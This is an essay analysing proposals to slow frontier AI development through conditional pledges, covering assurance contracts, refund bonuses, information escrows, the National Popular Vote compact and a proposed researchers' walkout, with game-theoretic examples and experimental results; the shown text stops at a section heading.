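The Next Web reported that the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The signers ask for an international effort because they don't expect anyone to slow down alone. Catalini's question would be a strong objection if they were asking only American companies to slow down. Some experts told Nolan that the answer could resemble nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits that the other can verify.

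That still doesn't show China would agree. The day before the launch, its Commerce Ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism". The AI Daily Brief argued that the signers knew pacing couldn't work without China and should have said so. Mentioning China would also have made the signatures more informative, because readers can't tell how many signers would support a slowdown that China didn't join.

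Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, raised a different objection: "It is their company. They could just stop." For most signers this isn't true. An engineer can quit, but her company will probably replace her and continue. Chief executives can stop their own companies' work, but not their rivals'. Vie McCoy, an OpenAI employee, defended the letter on these grounds, as a request for something companies can't do on their own.

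But leaders can do more than sign. The AI Daily Brief pointed out that co-founders and chief scientists have the standing to propose a date, draft criteria for slowing down or assemble a coalition. Schulman, who signed, also wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for slowing down before the government got involved. An executive risks very little by signing a popular letter, so a signature alone is weak evidence that he would slow his company down if those mechanisms existed.

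Critics also suspect the leading companies of using safety to protect their position. The policy analyst Adam Thierer called it outrageous for the two leading labs to ask for limits on the whole sector. Supporters can reply that limits on the most capable models would restrict the leaders first. But such limits could also stop smaller companies from catching up, depending on how governments write them. A ceiling on how capable any model may be would let others close the gap, but a cap on how fast any company may improve would preserve the leaders' advantage.

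Even a large number of signers wouldn't rule out self-interest, because employees who own equity would also gain if their company kept its lead. But some signers share the critics' worry. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted and said he firmly opposed regulatory capture, and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power in a few hands. Organizers could respond to the charge by adding a condition to the statement, such as a promise to support only limits that leave smaller companies free to catch up, which would give anyone seeking to protect a lead a reason not to sign.

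## Drafting a pledge that takes effect only if enough people sign

Signing an open letter doesn't commit anyone to further action. An engineer might be willing to stop work if enough colleagues stopped too, and a company might be willing to slow down if its rivals did, but neither wants to go first. An assurance contract addresses this problem with a pledge that binds its signers only if enough others sign, and otherwise lapses. Kickstarter uses the same rule, charging a project's backers only if their pledges reach its funding goal.

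### Why a safe pledge can still fail

Suppose five companies are considering a pledge to slow down for a year, which takes effect only if all five sign. If it does, each company gains 100 from the safer pace and pays 60 in lost progress and revenue, so it comes out 40 ahead. (These are made-up numbers.)

Without the condition, a company that signed would give up 60 whatever the others did. Signing would be worthwhile only if the company were more than 60% sure that all four others would sign, or about 88% sure of each one if they decided independently. With the condition, a company gets 40 if all five sign and 0 otherwise, so signing never leaves it worse off than not signing.

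But "nobody signs" is still an equilibrium, meaning that no company can do better by changing its decision alone. If none of the other four has signed, one company's signature won't bring the pledge into effect. Signing can also stall at three companies, because a fourth signature wouldn't be enough either.

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, studied projects that go ahead only if enough people make a fixed contribution. With or without refunds, it is an equilibrium for exactly enough people to contribute. When nobody chooses at random, every equilibrium that exists without refunds, including the bad ones, also exists with them, and refunds can add more. The three stuck signatures are one such addition. All three signers would withdraw if they had to pay 60 regardless, but under an assurance contract they gain nothing by withdrawing.

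Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, were more optimistic. In one of their examples, a streetlight costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two people. Each offers any amount, and a collector returns the money if the offers fall short. It is an equilibrium for both to offer nothing, since neither would pay 1 alone. But neither would sensibly offer more than 0.6, so an offer below 0.4 could never get the light built. Each might therefore as well offer at least 0.4, and if both reason this way, they will pay for the light. Similar reasoning would lead all five companies to sign, because signing is sometimes better than not signing and never worse.

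However, Bagnoli and Lipman assume that everyone knows what the project is worth to everyone else, and companies with hidden preferences don't know this about each other. A company that suspects a rival would gain only 50 from a slowdown expects that rival to refuse, which makes its own signature seem pointless. Signing also has small drawbacks, such as lawyers' fees and awkward questions from investors. If these amount to a loss of 5, a company should sign only if it sees more than a 12.5% chance that all four others will, or about 59% for each. One remedy is to pay signers if the pledge fails, so that a company gains something by signing even if no one else does.

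Suppose the pledge takes effect with four signatures, and all five companies benefit from the safer pace once four slow down. The table shows how much a company gains by signing.

| Other companies that sign | All five must sign | Four are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Four | +40 | −60 |
| Three | 0 | +40 |
| Two or fewer | 0 | 0 |

Every company would now like to be the one that stays out, because it would get 100 instead of 40. Four companies signing is an equilibrium, but nothing settles which company gets the free ride. Suppose they can't agree on that, and each signs with probability *r*. A company is indifferent between signing and staying out when

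40 × 4*r*³(1 − *r*) = 60*r*⁴.

The left side is what a company expects to gain by signing when exactly three others sign, and the right side is what it expects to lose by signing when all four do. This gives *r* = 8/11, or about 73%, and at that rate at least four companies sign only 58% of the time. The pledge fails the other 42% of the time, although all five companies would have been better off with it.

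A real race could turn out worse because the company that stays out may be the one least worried about the danger. By racing ahead, it could destroy much of the benefit for the other four. Requiring all five to sign prevents this but lets any one of them block the pledge.

### Pledges to speak

A pledge to make a joint public statement is easier to keep than a pledge to act. If people agree to have their names published once 200 have signed, the organizer can publish the list at that point without needing anything more from them. If they pledge to stop work once 200 have signed, each of them still has to stop, and any of them can back out at the last minute.

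*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes how a trusted holder can keep statements sealed until enough matching ones arrive. Its main example is sexual harassment. A student may not want to be the first to accuse a professor, because a lone accuser is easier to discredit. She could instead leave her allegation with an escrow agent, who would forward it only once somebody else accused the same professor. Since neither accuser knows about the other, investigators can be more confident that the second didn't copy the first. Sealed signatures on a pacing statement would have a similar advantage, because employees who can't see how many others have signed are less likely to be following the crowd.

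Escrows have had very different results. In 2004, 773 people at Yale secretly submitted 5,143 romantic interests, and the escrow matched 856 couples. Nebraska let people in lawsuits deposit sealed settlement offers, but 252 offers led to only one settlement, apparently because the other side usually made no offer. An escrow for a pacing statement could likewise stay sealed because few staff agree with the statement, or because few of those who agree have heard of the escrow.

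Ayres and Unkovic also simulated when an escrow would help, using rough guesses from professors and students about how victims would behave. They assumed that a professor harasses at most four students.

- If 10% of victims would report openly without an escrow, adding one that released allegations in pairs raised the chance that a harasser faced investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%. About 74% of the sealed allegations never came out.
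- If the escrow waited for three allegations instead, 97% never came out.
- If 70% of victims would report openly, adding the escrow lowered the chance of investigation slightly, from 94.6% to 93.8%, because some of them sealed their allegations instead.

Hundreds of people might sign a pacing statement, so its threshold can be far higher than three. But an employee who would have spoken openly may instead sign confidentially, and never be heard if the threshold isn't met. Ayres and Unkovic would let victims file an open complaint at any time, even after placing one in escrow, and organizers should likewise let signers speak openly at any time.

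An escrow can also start a cascade that would fail if people had to act publicly from the start. In the second of Granovetter's crowds, one person acts and 99 wait. If all 100 gave their thresholds to an escrow agent, the agent would see that acting together would meet everyone's threshold, since each person would be joined by 99 others. The agent could then release all 100 names at once.

The nonprofit Callisto runs an escrow for survivors of sexual assault on US campuses. Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) describe a cryptographic design for detecting repeat perpetrators in *Callisto*. A survivor enters something that identifies the perpetrator, such as a phone number or social media handle, and the software looks for matching entries. According to Callisto's *Our Impact*, survivors who match get free, confidential advice on their legal options, whether or not they report. Organizers of a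 pacing statement could similarly tell signers when the threshold is reached and give them two days to reconsider, although a few withdrawals could then bring the number of signers back below the threshold.

Callisto opened the system to every US college in the fall of 2023, and survivors in 49 states have since created accounts. Some perpetrators have been named by three or more survivors, but Callisto gives no total number of matches there, so its success rate is unclear. The organization nearly closed in September 2024, when it stopped accepting new accounts and said it needed $1 million to survive (Callisto, 2024). If it dissolved, it would have to delete survivors' data after giving them time to download their records. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Callisto Vault*, a directory entry last modified in March 2026, lists the system as active. Anyone holding sealed names for a pacing pledge should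 have enough money to outlast the pledge, and should tell signers what will happen to their names if the money runs out.

### A pledge to act that has waited two decades

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is a pledge among US states to give their electoral votes to whichever presidential candidate wins the most votes nationwide. It takes effect only when its members hold at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes, enough to decide the election. Until then, each member can keep choosing its electors as before.

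Greene's *Democrats Now Have the Power to Nullify the Electoral College. Here's How* (2026) reports that 18 states and the District of Columbia have joined the compact over the past two decades. Together they have 222 electoral votes, which is 48 short of the number the compact needs to take effect. In the November midterms, Democrats won full control of five more states, which have 61 votes between them: Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. But Associated Press' *Democrats have gained control in more states* (2026) found that some governors were noncommittal, and Arizona's declined to say whether she wanted to join. In 2019 a Democratic governor of Nevada vetoed a bill to join, saying that a national popular vote would reduce the influence of smaller states.

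The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact sets its threshold in electoral votes instead of states because electoral votes decide the election. A pledge among AI companies could similarly count the share of computing power that signers control, so that three small companies couldn't substitute for one large one. But an AI company that refuses to sign can keep racing, whereas no outside state can undo the compact's result once its members have 270 votes.

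The compact governs an election only if its members have enough electoral votes on July 20 of that year, according to National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*. Under the text enacted by the Massachusetts Legislature, a state may withdraw, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term takes effect only after the next president or vice president has qualified. Since terms end on January 20, a state that dislikes how the campaign is going can't back out for that election after July 20.

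The five states that could now complete the compact are all swing states, which get much of their influence from the current system. Similarly, the last AI company needed to trigger a pledge may be the one that benefits most from the race. The compact has never taken effect, so it provides no evidence about whether signers keep their word.

### The proposal for a researchers' walkout

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a pledge for individual researchers. Each would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each frontier developer also signed. The proposed developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but *N* and *K* remain undecided. Signers could take a vacation or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do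 only safety research. The author asked for feedback but could not lead the effort at the time.

Organizers would check where signers work and keep their names secret unless the pledge took effect. A website would show how many people had signed at each company without naming the companies, for example 27 at A, 98 at B and 125 at C. If *N* is 100, a reader can see that A is furthest behind, but not whether A is her own company, where she could recruit people. Managers might still guess which company is theirs if, for example, they warned staff about the pledge on Monday and B's total fell by 20 on Tuesday.

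Blind signatures could confirm that signers work at a company without revealing who they are, but this pledge also needs their real names in case it takes effect. Organizers could encrypt the names and split the key among several independent holders, so that no single holder could read the list early. They would also have to let people withdraw when their circumstances change, and remove anyone who leaves the company. Withdrawals are most likely just when the pledge is about to succeed. If 99 people have signed and the next signature would trigger a strike, signers who never expected one may quickly remove their names.

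Staff on work visas risk more than their colleagues. The proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad, though some now have citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer on an H-1B visa who lost her job on the first day of a three-month walkout might have to find a new sponsor before the walkout ended. Letting signers switch to safety research would reduce this risk if their employer agreed.

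Researchers in China who sign may face government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs. If the pledge includes DeepSeek and Alibaba and too few people at either company dare to sign, it won't take effect anywhere. If organizers leave those companies out, some American researchers may refuse to sign because a walkout could help China catch up. Organizers could offer one version that includes the Chinese companies and one that doesn't, and let people sign either or both.

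Even a successful walkout might not slow AI development much. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 researchers stop work for three months. The company loses 150 person-months of work, about as much as its whole research staff does in four and a half days. The loss could be greater if those 50 include the only people who know how to run a particular system, or smaller if their colleagues can hand the work to AI agents. One commenter on the proposal argued that progress may depend more on resources than on researchers. The author replied that companies still need their researchers, but that researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact.

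Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, which makes this doubt more serious but doesn't settle it. People may still choose which experiments to run and notice when a result is wrong. If that work is the bottleneck, losing a few of them could hold up many agents. Also, if cautious researchers walk out for three months and enthusiasts stay, the company may make its riskiest decisions with fewer people objecting.

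*K* matters too. The same commenter estimated that developers such as Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were two to five months behind the leader. If a walkout at the leading companies lasts longer than that and these developers don't take part, they could take the lead. A short walkout would carry less of this risk and would mainly draw the attention of the public and government.

### Choosing a threshold and company quotas

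Many pledges never reach their threshold. The founder of Spartacus.app, a website for conditional pledges, wrote in a 2026 update on Manifund that its small pilots rarely succeeded. He blamed problems with the website and the difficulty of finding groups when they were ready to act. The project now focuses on AI safety, and nine organizations have signed non-binding letters saying they would try it if it gets funding.

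A threshold doesn't automatically encourage cooperation. *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2010) reports a one-shot experiment in which imposing minimum sizes on group projects was "ineffective at best and often counterproductive" over a range of thresholds and refund rates.

Organizers should first work out how many people the action needs, then find out how many would sign at each possible threshold. A higher threshold can attract people who wouldn't act in a small group, but it can also be too high to reach. Here is an invented example for a company of 1,000 people.

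| Threshold | People who would sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 60 people act |
| 100 | 150 | 150 people act |
| 200 | 180 | Nobody acts |

The best threshold in this example is 100, unless 150 people are too few to make a difference. To find the best threshold, organizers could confidentially survey staff about the smallest group they would join. They could also let each signer write in her own minimum. The pledge would then take effect for the largest group whose minimums are all met, which in this example is the same 150 people.

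With a single total across all companies, most of the signers could come from one company. If the threshold is 500 and 450 of the signers work at Anthropic, the walkout will mostly slow Anthropic. Quotas for each company prevent this, but then the pledge fails if any one company misses its quota. If each of seven companies has an independent 90% chance of meeting its quota, all seven will do so only 48% of the time. At least six will do so 85% of the time, but if six are enough, the seventh may benefit from the others slowing down without slowing much itself. A reasonable compromise is to require the closest rivals to meet their quotas and allow one of the other companies to miss.

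Quotas should also reflect each company's size. Fifty signers might be half of one company's research team and a small fraction of another's. A quota of 10% of each company's model developers would be fairer, but organizers would need reliable headcounts, which a company could dispute by changing who counts as a developer.

### Deadlines and visible counts

A pledge without a deadline can hold signers to a decision they made under different circumstances. Someone who signed in January might have a new baby, a different manager or a change of opinion by October. But if the deadline is too short, a pledge can fail when another month would have brought in enough signatures. Organizers could follow the compact and check the count on fixed dates, such as the first day of each quarter. Signers could withdraw until a week before each count, and organizers would use that week to confirm that everyone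 still works at the company. The pledge should expire after about a year unless people sign again.

Showing the count helps people see when their signature could matter. If 95 of the required 100 have signed, the next few people have a strong reason to join. But if the website shows 6 signatures after a month, potential signers may give up, even if most of them would have joined once the count reached 50. Hiding the count avoids this, but people may then suspect that the pledge has failed or that the organizers are lying about how many have signed. Organizers could reveal the count only after it passes half of the threshold, though everyone would soon infer from continued silence that it hadn't. An outside auditor who confirms the hidden count would at least address the suspicion of lying.

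A pledge that fails publicly can make support look much smaller than it is. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees would join a walkout if at least 200 people signed up, but only half of them hear about the pledge and only half of those trust the website. The pledge gets 75 signatures and fails. A headline could report that only 75 of 1,000 employees were willing to stop work, when 300 were. Employees would lower their guesses about how many colleagues agree, and the next pledge would be harder to fill. Company quotas could make the impression even more misleading, because a pledge with 600 signers can fail if one company supplies only three.

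The researchers' proposal treats a failed pledge as useful evidence that researchers are reluctant to act, which would weaken the case for industry self-regulation. But the pledge could also fail because of visa rules, distrust of the website or the absence of a single company. Organizers should therefore run a confidential survey first and publish the results. If the pledge later fails, readers can compare the number who signed with the number who favored the action.

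### Proof that signers did what they promised

Once a pledge to slow down takes effect, each company can save its 60 by quietly breaking it. A researcher who promised to stop work faces a similar temptation, since she could keep her job and let the others take the risk. The pledge therefore has to specify what counts as stopping and who will check.

The options in the researchers' proposal are hard to check. An employee might call her work safety research although it also makes models more capable. Someone who takes three weeks of vacation may have planned it anyway. A stricter pledge could list the projects that signers must leave and ask two colleagues who also signed to confirm that each person has left them. Companies that sign could agree to let outside inspectors examine how they use their computing power. A drawback of strict rules is that they give managers an exact list of who refused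 to do what.

Organizers can limit the damage from broken promises by dividing the action into short stages. A 12-week walkout could begin with one week and continue only if at least *N* people at each company confirm that they took part. An honest signer whose colleagues stay at their desks would lose a week instead of three months. But each stage gives people a chance to drop out. If *N* is 100 and exactly 100 people walk out, one person returning to work after the first week would end the walkout for everyone. The threshold for continuing should therefore be lower than the threshold for starting, perhaps 80.

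## Adding a payment for signers if the pledge fails

An assurance contract spares a company from slowing down alone, but a company that expects the others to refuse still has no reason to sign. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (1998) suggested paying the signers if the pledge fails. He called this a dominant assurance contract because signing can become a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever everyone else does. Economists now often call the payment a refund bonus.

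In Tabarrok's contract, a sponsor makes an offer to *N* people and needs *K* of them to sign. If fewer than *K* sign, the sponsor pays each signer *F*. If *K* or more sign, each signer pays *S*, and the sponsor provides something worth *V* to all *N* people. A signer therefore gets *F* if the contract fails and *V* − *S* if it succeeds. Someone who refuses gets nothing if it fails and *V* if it succeeds.

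Tabarrok imagines a town that has to build a six-foot dike before a flood. People may stay home because they expect others to build it without them, or because they fear too few others will come and their work will wash away. Even someone who would never knowingly free ride can have that fear. The payment removes the fear, but doesn't always stop free riding.

### When all five companies must sign

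The five companies from the previous section each gain 100 from a joint slowdown and give up 60 to take part. Now each signer also receives a payment of 5 if the pledge fails.

| Other companies that sign | Result of signing | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Four | +40 | 0 |
| Three or fewer | +5 | 0 |

Signing is better in both rows, so no company has to guess what the others will do. All five sign, the pledge takes effect, and the sponsor pays nothing. Tabarrok compares this to a promise to repay depositors in full if there is a run on their bank. Depositors who trust the promise have no reason to run, so the bank never has to keep it.

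In this version of the theory, the payment can be tiny, as long as it exceeds the cost of signing. If signing costs a company 5, a payment of 6 leaves it 1 ahead even if nobody else signs. The companies also have to believe the sponsor will pay, and Tabarrok assumes they can enforce the contract.

### When four signatures are enough

If the pledge needs only four of the five companies, signing is no longer always best.

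| Other companies that sign | Result of signing | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Four | +40 | +100 |
| Three | +40 | 0 |
| Two or fewer | +5 | 0 |

A company that expects the other four to sign should now refuse. The payment still helps because "nobody signs" is no longer an equilibrium, since any company could sign alone and collect 5. Tabarrok shows that if no company chooses at random, exactly four companies sign in every equilibrium.

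If they can't agree on which one stays out, and each signs with probability *r*, a company is indifferent when

40 × 4*r*³(1 − *r*) + 5 × [1 − 4*r*³(1 − *r*) − *r*⁴] = 60*r*⁴.

The only new term, in square brackets, is the chance that two or fewer others sign. Solving this gives *r* ≈ 74%. At least four companies then sign 62% of the time, compared with 58% without the payment. A payment of 20 would raise that to 68%.

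Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas found a larger effect in an experiment about property owners deciding whether to sell. A project needed several owners to agree, and those who held out could earn more than those who sold. *Breaking Ground* (2026), a post on Tabarrok's blog Marginal Revolution, reports that in the second half of the sessions, owners with a bonus made 35% more sales and reached the required number nearly twice as often. How much a bonus helps depends on the payoffs, so these figures don't carry over directly to AI companies.

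### What a paid signature reveals

Tabarrok distinguishes between getting people to reveal what a project is worth to them and getting them to contribute to it. He designed his contract to get contributions, so anyone who uses it to uncover hidden preferences should expect some misleading signatures.

Suppose one of the companies would gain only 50 from the slowdown. It would lose 10 if the pledge took effect, so it would refuse to sign a plain assurance contract. With a payment of 5, and all five signatures required, signing is worth

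5(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 5 − 15*q*,

where *q* is the chance that the other four sign. This is positive if *q* is below one-third. The company would then sign a pledge it opposes, because it expects to be paid when the pledge fails. More generally, a company that would lose *L* from the slowdown signs for the payment when *q* is below *F*/(*F* + *L*).

Organizers sometimes welcome such signers. Marginal Revolution's *Towards a Platform for Dominant Assurance Contracts* (2023) told readers that if they thought nobody would support one fundraiser, they should donate and "make some money".

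To see how badly this can distort a count, suppose each company is equally likely to gain 100 or 50, and knows only its own figure. With the payment, companies that gain 100 always sign. If no company that gains 50 signed, the pledge would almost certainly fail, and those companies would all want to sign for the payment. If they all signed, the pledge would certainly take effect, and they would all regret signing. In equilibrium, they sign 52% of the time, which makes *q* exactly one-third.

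| | No payment | Payment of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a company signs | 50% | 76% |
| Chance that all five sign | 3% | 25% |
| Chance that a signer wants the slowdown | 100% | 66% |

The payment makes success eight times as likely, but a third of the signatures no longer reveal a preference for caution. The payment also makes a successful pledge more fragile, because on average between one and two of the five signers would be better off if it collapsed and would welcome an excuse to leave.

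But refusals become more informative. A company that wants a slowdown might refuse to sign a plain pledge because it expects the pledge to fail. If all five must sign and the payment exceeds the cost of signing, a company that expects failure still gains by signing, so one that refuses probably doesn't want the slowdown on those terms. If four signatures are enough, a company that refuses may instead be hoping to benefit from the others' slowdown without slowing down itself.

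If each company has an 80% chance of gaining 100, rather than a 50% chance, the chance that the other four sign is at least 41%, and no company signs for the payment alone. Paid signatures are therefore most trustworthy when people already expect the pledge to succeed. This is another reason to publish the results of a confidential survey before launching a pledge.

Organizers could also let signers waive the payment in advance, and publish how many did. Someone who signs only for the money gains nothing by waiving it. But some sincere signers will also want the money, so the number who waive it would be a minimum estimate of how many are sincere.

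### Laboratory tests

Companies might agree to slow down by different amounts. *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014) lets people choose how much to offer and makes the bonus proportional to the offer. Suppose a pledge takes effect once companies promise to withdraw a total of 100 units of computing power from AI research. If their promises add up to 90, any of them could promise one more unit and earn a bigger bonus without having to withdraw anything. In theory, companies keep raising their promises this way until the total reaches 100, when the pledge takes effect and nobody gets a bonus.

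Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, add that the bonuses must not total more than the project's net value. For the five companies, that limit is 5 × 40, or 200. Their experiment, the first to test refund bonuses, examined the effects of information, bonus size and group size. Tabarrok's essay *Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) reports that bonuses increased the provision of public goods.

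The most detailed results come from Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*. They put Purdue students in groups of ten and gave them two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned how much the project was worth to them, from 20 to 100. Students could see the running total and contribute as often as they liked, and they got their money back if the total fell short of 300.

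Some projects offered no bonus. Others offered 20% of whatever a student had contributed, either at any time or only in the first minute.

| Bonus | Projects that succeeded | Average shortfall when they failed | Average raised by halfway | Average bonuses paid per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 | 164 | 0 |
| 20%, at any time | 60.5% | 29 | 165 | 21 |
| 20%, first minute only | 67.0% | 50 | 234 | 13 |

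Both bonuses clearly improved the success rate, but the difference between them could be due to chance. The clearest advantage of the early bonus was that it cost less. When students could earn a bonus at any time, many waited until the last few seconds, and some groups ran out of time. The early bonus got them to contribute sooner, and they kept contributing after it expired. Without a bonus, groups that started slowly rarely recovered. Cason and colleagues think this is because people took a slow start as a sign that others were free riding.

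An AI pledge could similarly pay only those who sign in the first month. This may work less well if organizers keep the count secret, since early signatures can't encourage people who don't know about them.

The experiment has two limitations that matter for AI. Every project was worth more to the group than it cost, with a combined value of at least 469 for a price of 300, so we can't infer from the results what a bonus does in a group that mostly opposes the project, which is the case organizers most need to recognize. Students also always had two projects to choose from, and any project without a bonus was paired with one that had some kind of bonus. Some of the difference in success may have come from students moving money between the two, although the researchers found little sign of this in their statistical checks.

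Threshold rules may also matter less when a partial effort does some good. *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) tested a game in which contributions produced some benefit even if the group missed the threshold. Almost all groups reached the threshold, and automatic refunds increased contributions only slightly. If a slowdown by three companies would still make AI somewhat safer, a refund bonus might add less than it did at Purdue.

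### Attempts outside the laboratory

The few real trials have been tiny. Yaseen Mowzer, who later built a website for these contracts, knew of four when he wrote *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* (2023), and considered only one a success.

| Project | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to the Center for Election Science | – | Succeeded, with $300 from 20 people |
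| Review of a book | 10 people | Failed, with 9 people |
| Dark mode for a prediction-market website | $2,500 in play money | Failed, but the website added dark mode anyway |
| House dinners in Berkeley | $700 | Failed |

Arjun Panickssery, who offered the book review, asked people to send $20 and promised them $25 back if fewer than ten did so. He lost $45. The house dinners were his second attempt, and the payment links didn't work for the first few days.

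Mowzer then asked for $629 to spend a month working on his website and raised $2,172.67, more than three times his target. But his donors had just read a long argument for refund bonuses, so they were probably unusually keen to see one work. Liu, Li and Swallow (2020), in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets*, also ran a field pilot to raise money for environmental improvements to farming. None of these projects asked anybody to stop working or to risk a job.

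The payment can also make a project look disreputable. The top comment on the house dinners called the offer a scam, and the next suggested it was illegal. A pledge to slow AI would attract much more hostile attention. Its opponents could say activists were paying engineers to sign, which would be true if the pledge failed. Mowzer suggests presenting the payment as thanks for supporting something the organizers couldn't deliver.

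### Who would pay?

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for using a refund bonus in a pledge to slow AI. Mowzer hoped to fund AI safety research, and the walkout a researcher proposed in May includes no payment if it fails.

One obstacle is that a slowdown earns the sponsor no money. Tabarrok's sponsor collects *S* from every signer when a contract succeeds, so it has a reason to risk *F*. The 60 that an AI company gives up by slowing down is lost progress and revenue, which nobody receives. The sponsor could charge each of the five companies a fee of 5 if the pledge took effect. It would earn 25 from a success and lose at most 20 from a failure, so it would break even if the pledge succeeded 44% of the time. Charging engineers a fee just as they gave up their salaries would be much harder.

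*Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts can't raise much money when it is hard to identify many people who value the project above some minimum. Hidden preferences create this difficulty. In one of Tabarrok's examples, the amounts people value the project at are private and evenly spread, and the most profitable contract for a large group fails half the time. A sponsor should therefore expect to make the payments quite often, even though in the simplest version of the theory it never makes them.

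A philanthropist who wants a slowdown might accept that risk, and the sums are manageable for a pledge among staff. About 1,200 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* a day after its launch. Paying that many people $1,000 each would cost $1.2 million, and $10,000 each would cost $12 million.

The offer can also give staff evidence that the pledge will succeed. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) argues that sponsors with strong projects are more likely to offer bonuses because they are less likely to have to pay them. If an organizer has seen the results of a confidential survey and then commits $5 million to the payments, staff might infer that many of their colleagues will sign. They should infer less if the money comes from a donor who would back any attempt to slow AI, however unlikely to succeed.

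Companies could also fund the payments themselves, without an outside donor. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer that would use frontier companies' own money to enforce safety standards. A pledge could pool the companies' money in a similar way. Suppose each of the five companies deposits 5. If all of them sign or none does, they get their deposits back. Otherwise, the signers divide the 25. A company that refuses alone loses 5, and the four signers each gain 1.25. But a company that plans to refuse won't want to make the deposit, so the deposit would have to be a condition of something else the company wants, such as insurance.

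### Payments, salaries and job guarantees

An engineer may worry most about what happens to her if the pledge succeeds. A refund bonus doesn't help with that, since she gets it only if the pledge fails and she doesn't have to walk out. She might need three months of replacement salary, a lawyer, or a guaranteed job if her employer dismisses her.

This kind of support doesn't attract people who expect the pledge to fail. Suppose a slowdown is worth 50 to a researcher and walking out would cost her 60. If a fund covers 20 of that cost, she gains 10 if the walkout happens, so she has a sincere reason to sign. But the fund has to pay out when the pledge succeeds, and replacing three months' pay for 700 people at $30,000 a month each would cost $63 million. A job guarantee should be for work outside AI capabilities research, or the walkout might only move researchers between frontier developers.

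Organizers could offer legal help and job guarantees even if the pledge fails, to signers whose employers find out and punish them. Few people would sign just to get these protections, since they are worth little to anyone who isn't harmed. But they only make up for a loss, so someone who thinks the pledge is hopeless would still gain nothing by signing. A small additional payment would give that person a reason to sign.

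### How large a payment?

A bonus of a few thousand dollars can be enough even for employees with millions of dollars in equity, if signing is unlikely to cost them that equity. Suppose an engineer has $500,000 in unvested shares and sees a 2% chance that her employer will find out she signed and dismiss her. Her expected loss is $10,000, so a payment of $5,000 won't persuade her to sign a pledge she expects to fail. If better security reduced that chance to 0.1%, her expected loss would be $500. With 1,200 signers, protecting their names could save the sponsor millions of dollars. But a bank transfer or tax record of the payment could reveal that someone signed.

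Refund bonuses look less useful for pledges among companies than for pledges among staff. If each unit in the five-company example is worth $100 million, slowing down costs each company $6 billion. A payment of 5 is then $500 million, and four of them would cost the sponsor $2 billion. In theory, a few million dollars would be enough if signing cost a company only its lawyers' time, but that amount is unlikely to change the mind of a company that worries about how investors will react to its signature.

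A small payment attracts fewer insincere signers. With a payment of 1 instead of 5, the company that would lose 10 signs only if it thinks the chance of success is below 9%. But larger bonuses tended to work better at Purdue, where Cason and colleagues found a success rate of 67% with an early bonus of 20% and 49% with a bonus of 10%. Organizers should pay just enough to cover the cost of signing if they mainly want to learn what people prefer, but may want to pay more if they mainly want the pledge to take effect.

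### Ways to abuse the payment

A company that blocks a five-company pledge by refusing to sign gives up only a payment of 5, while the sponsor has to pay the other four a total of 20.

Quotas make a staff pledge vulnerable in a similar way. Suppose seven companies must each supply 100 signers, and 110 people at one of them are willing to sign. Its managers can make the pledge fail by dissuading just 11 of them. If the other six companies each have 150 signers, the sponsor then owes money to about 1,000 people. A fixed pool of, say, $1 million, divided equally among the signers, would cap this loss. It would also shrink each signer's payment as more people signed for the money.

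Mowzer wants fundraisers to show a progress bar, partly because it attracts speculators when a project is falling short. That makes sense for a fundraiser, since a speculator's $20 pays for a book review just like anyone else's, but attracting speculators could ruin a walkout. If 80 sincere signers and 30 speculators pass a threshold of 100, the pledge takes effect, but perhaps only 80 people stop work. Someone who never intends to keep her promise has good reason to sign, because she gets paid if the pledge fails and can keep working if it succeeds.

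A deposit would discourage people from signing in bad faith to collect the payment. Suppose each signer puts down $10,000 and loses it if the pledge takes effect and she doesn't stop work. If signers receive $1,000 when the pledge fails, signing in bad faith would be worthwhile only if the chance of the pledge taking effect were below 1 in 11. The deposit would also deter sincere signers who don't have $10,000 to spare, so organizers might have to lend it to them.

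The payment shouldn't exceed what sincere signers expect to gain from the slowdown. A company that gets 40 if the pledge succeeds and 50 if it fails has an incentive to sign and then quietly encourage another company to refuse.

A sponsor whose pledge is one signature short may also be tempted to invent the last signer to avoid paying the others. Panickssery could have avoided his $45 loss by having a friend send the tenth $20. In a walkout, a hundred people could stop work because of one false name when the pledge had actually failed, so someone independent of the sponsor should check the names before anyone acts.

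## Matching companies' conditions for slowing down

Several AI companies and their leaders have said that they would slow down, or would like to, if others did too. Comparing these statements should show who is already willing to slow down with whom, but they differ in what the speaker would do, who else would have to act, and how anyone would check compliance.

### What companies and leaders offered before September 2026

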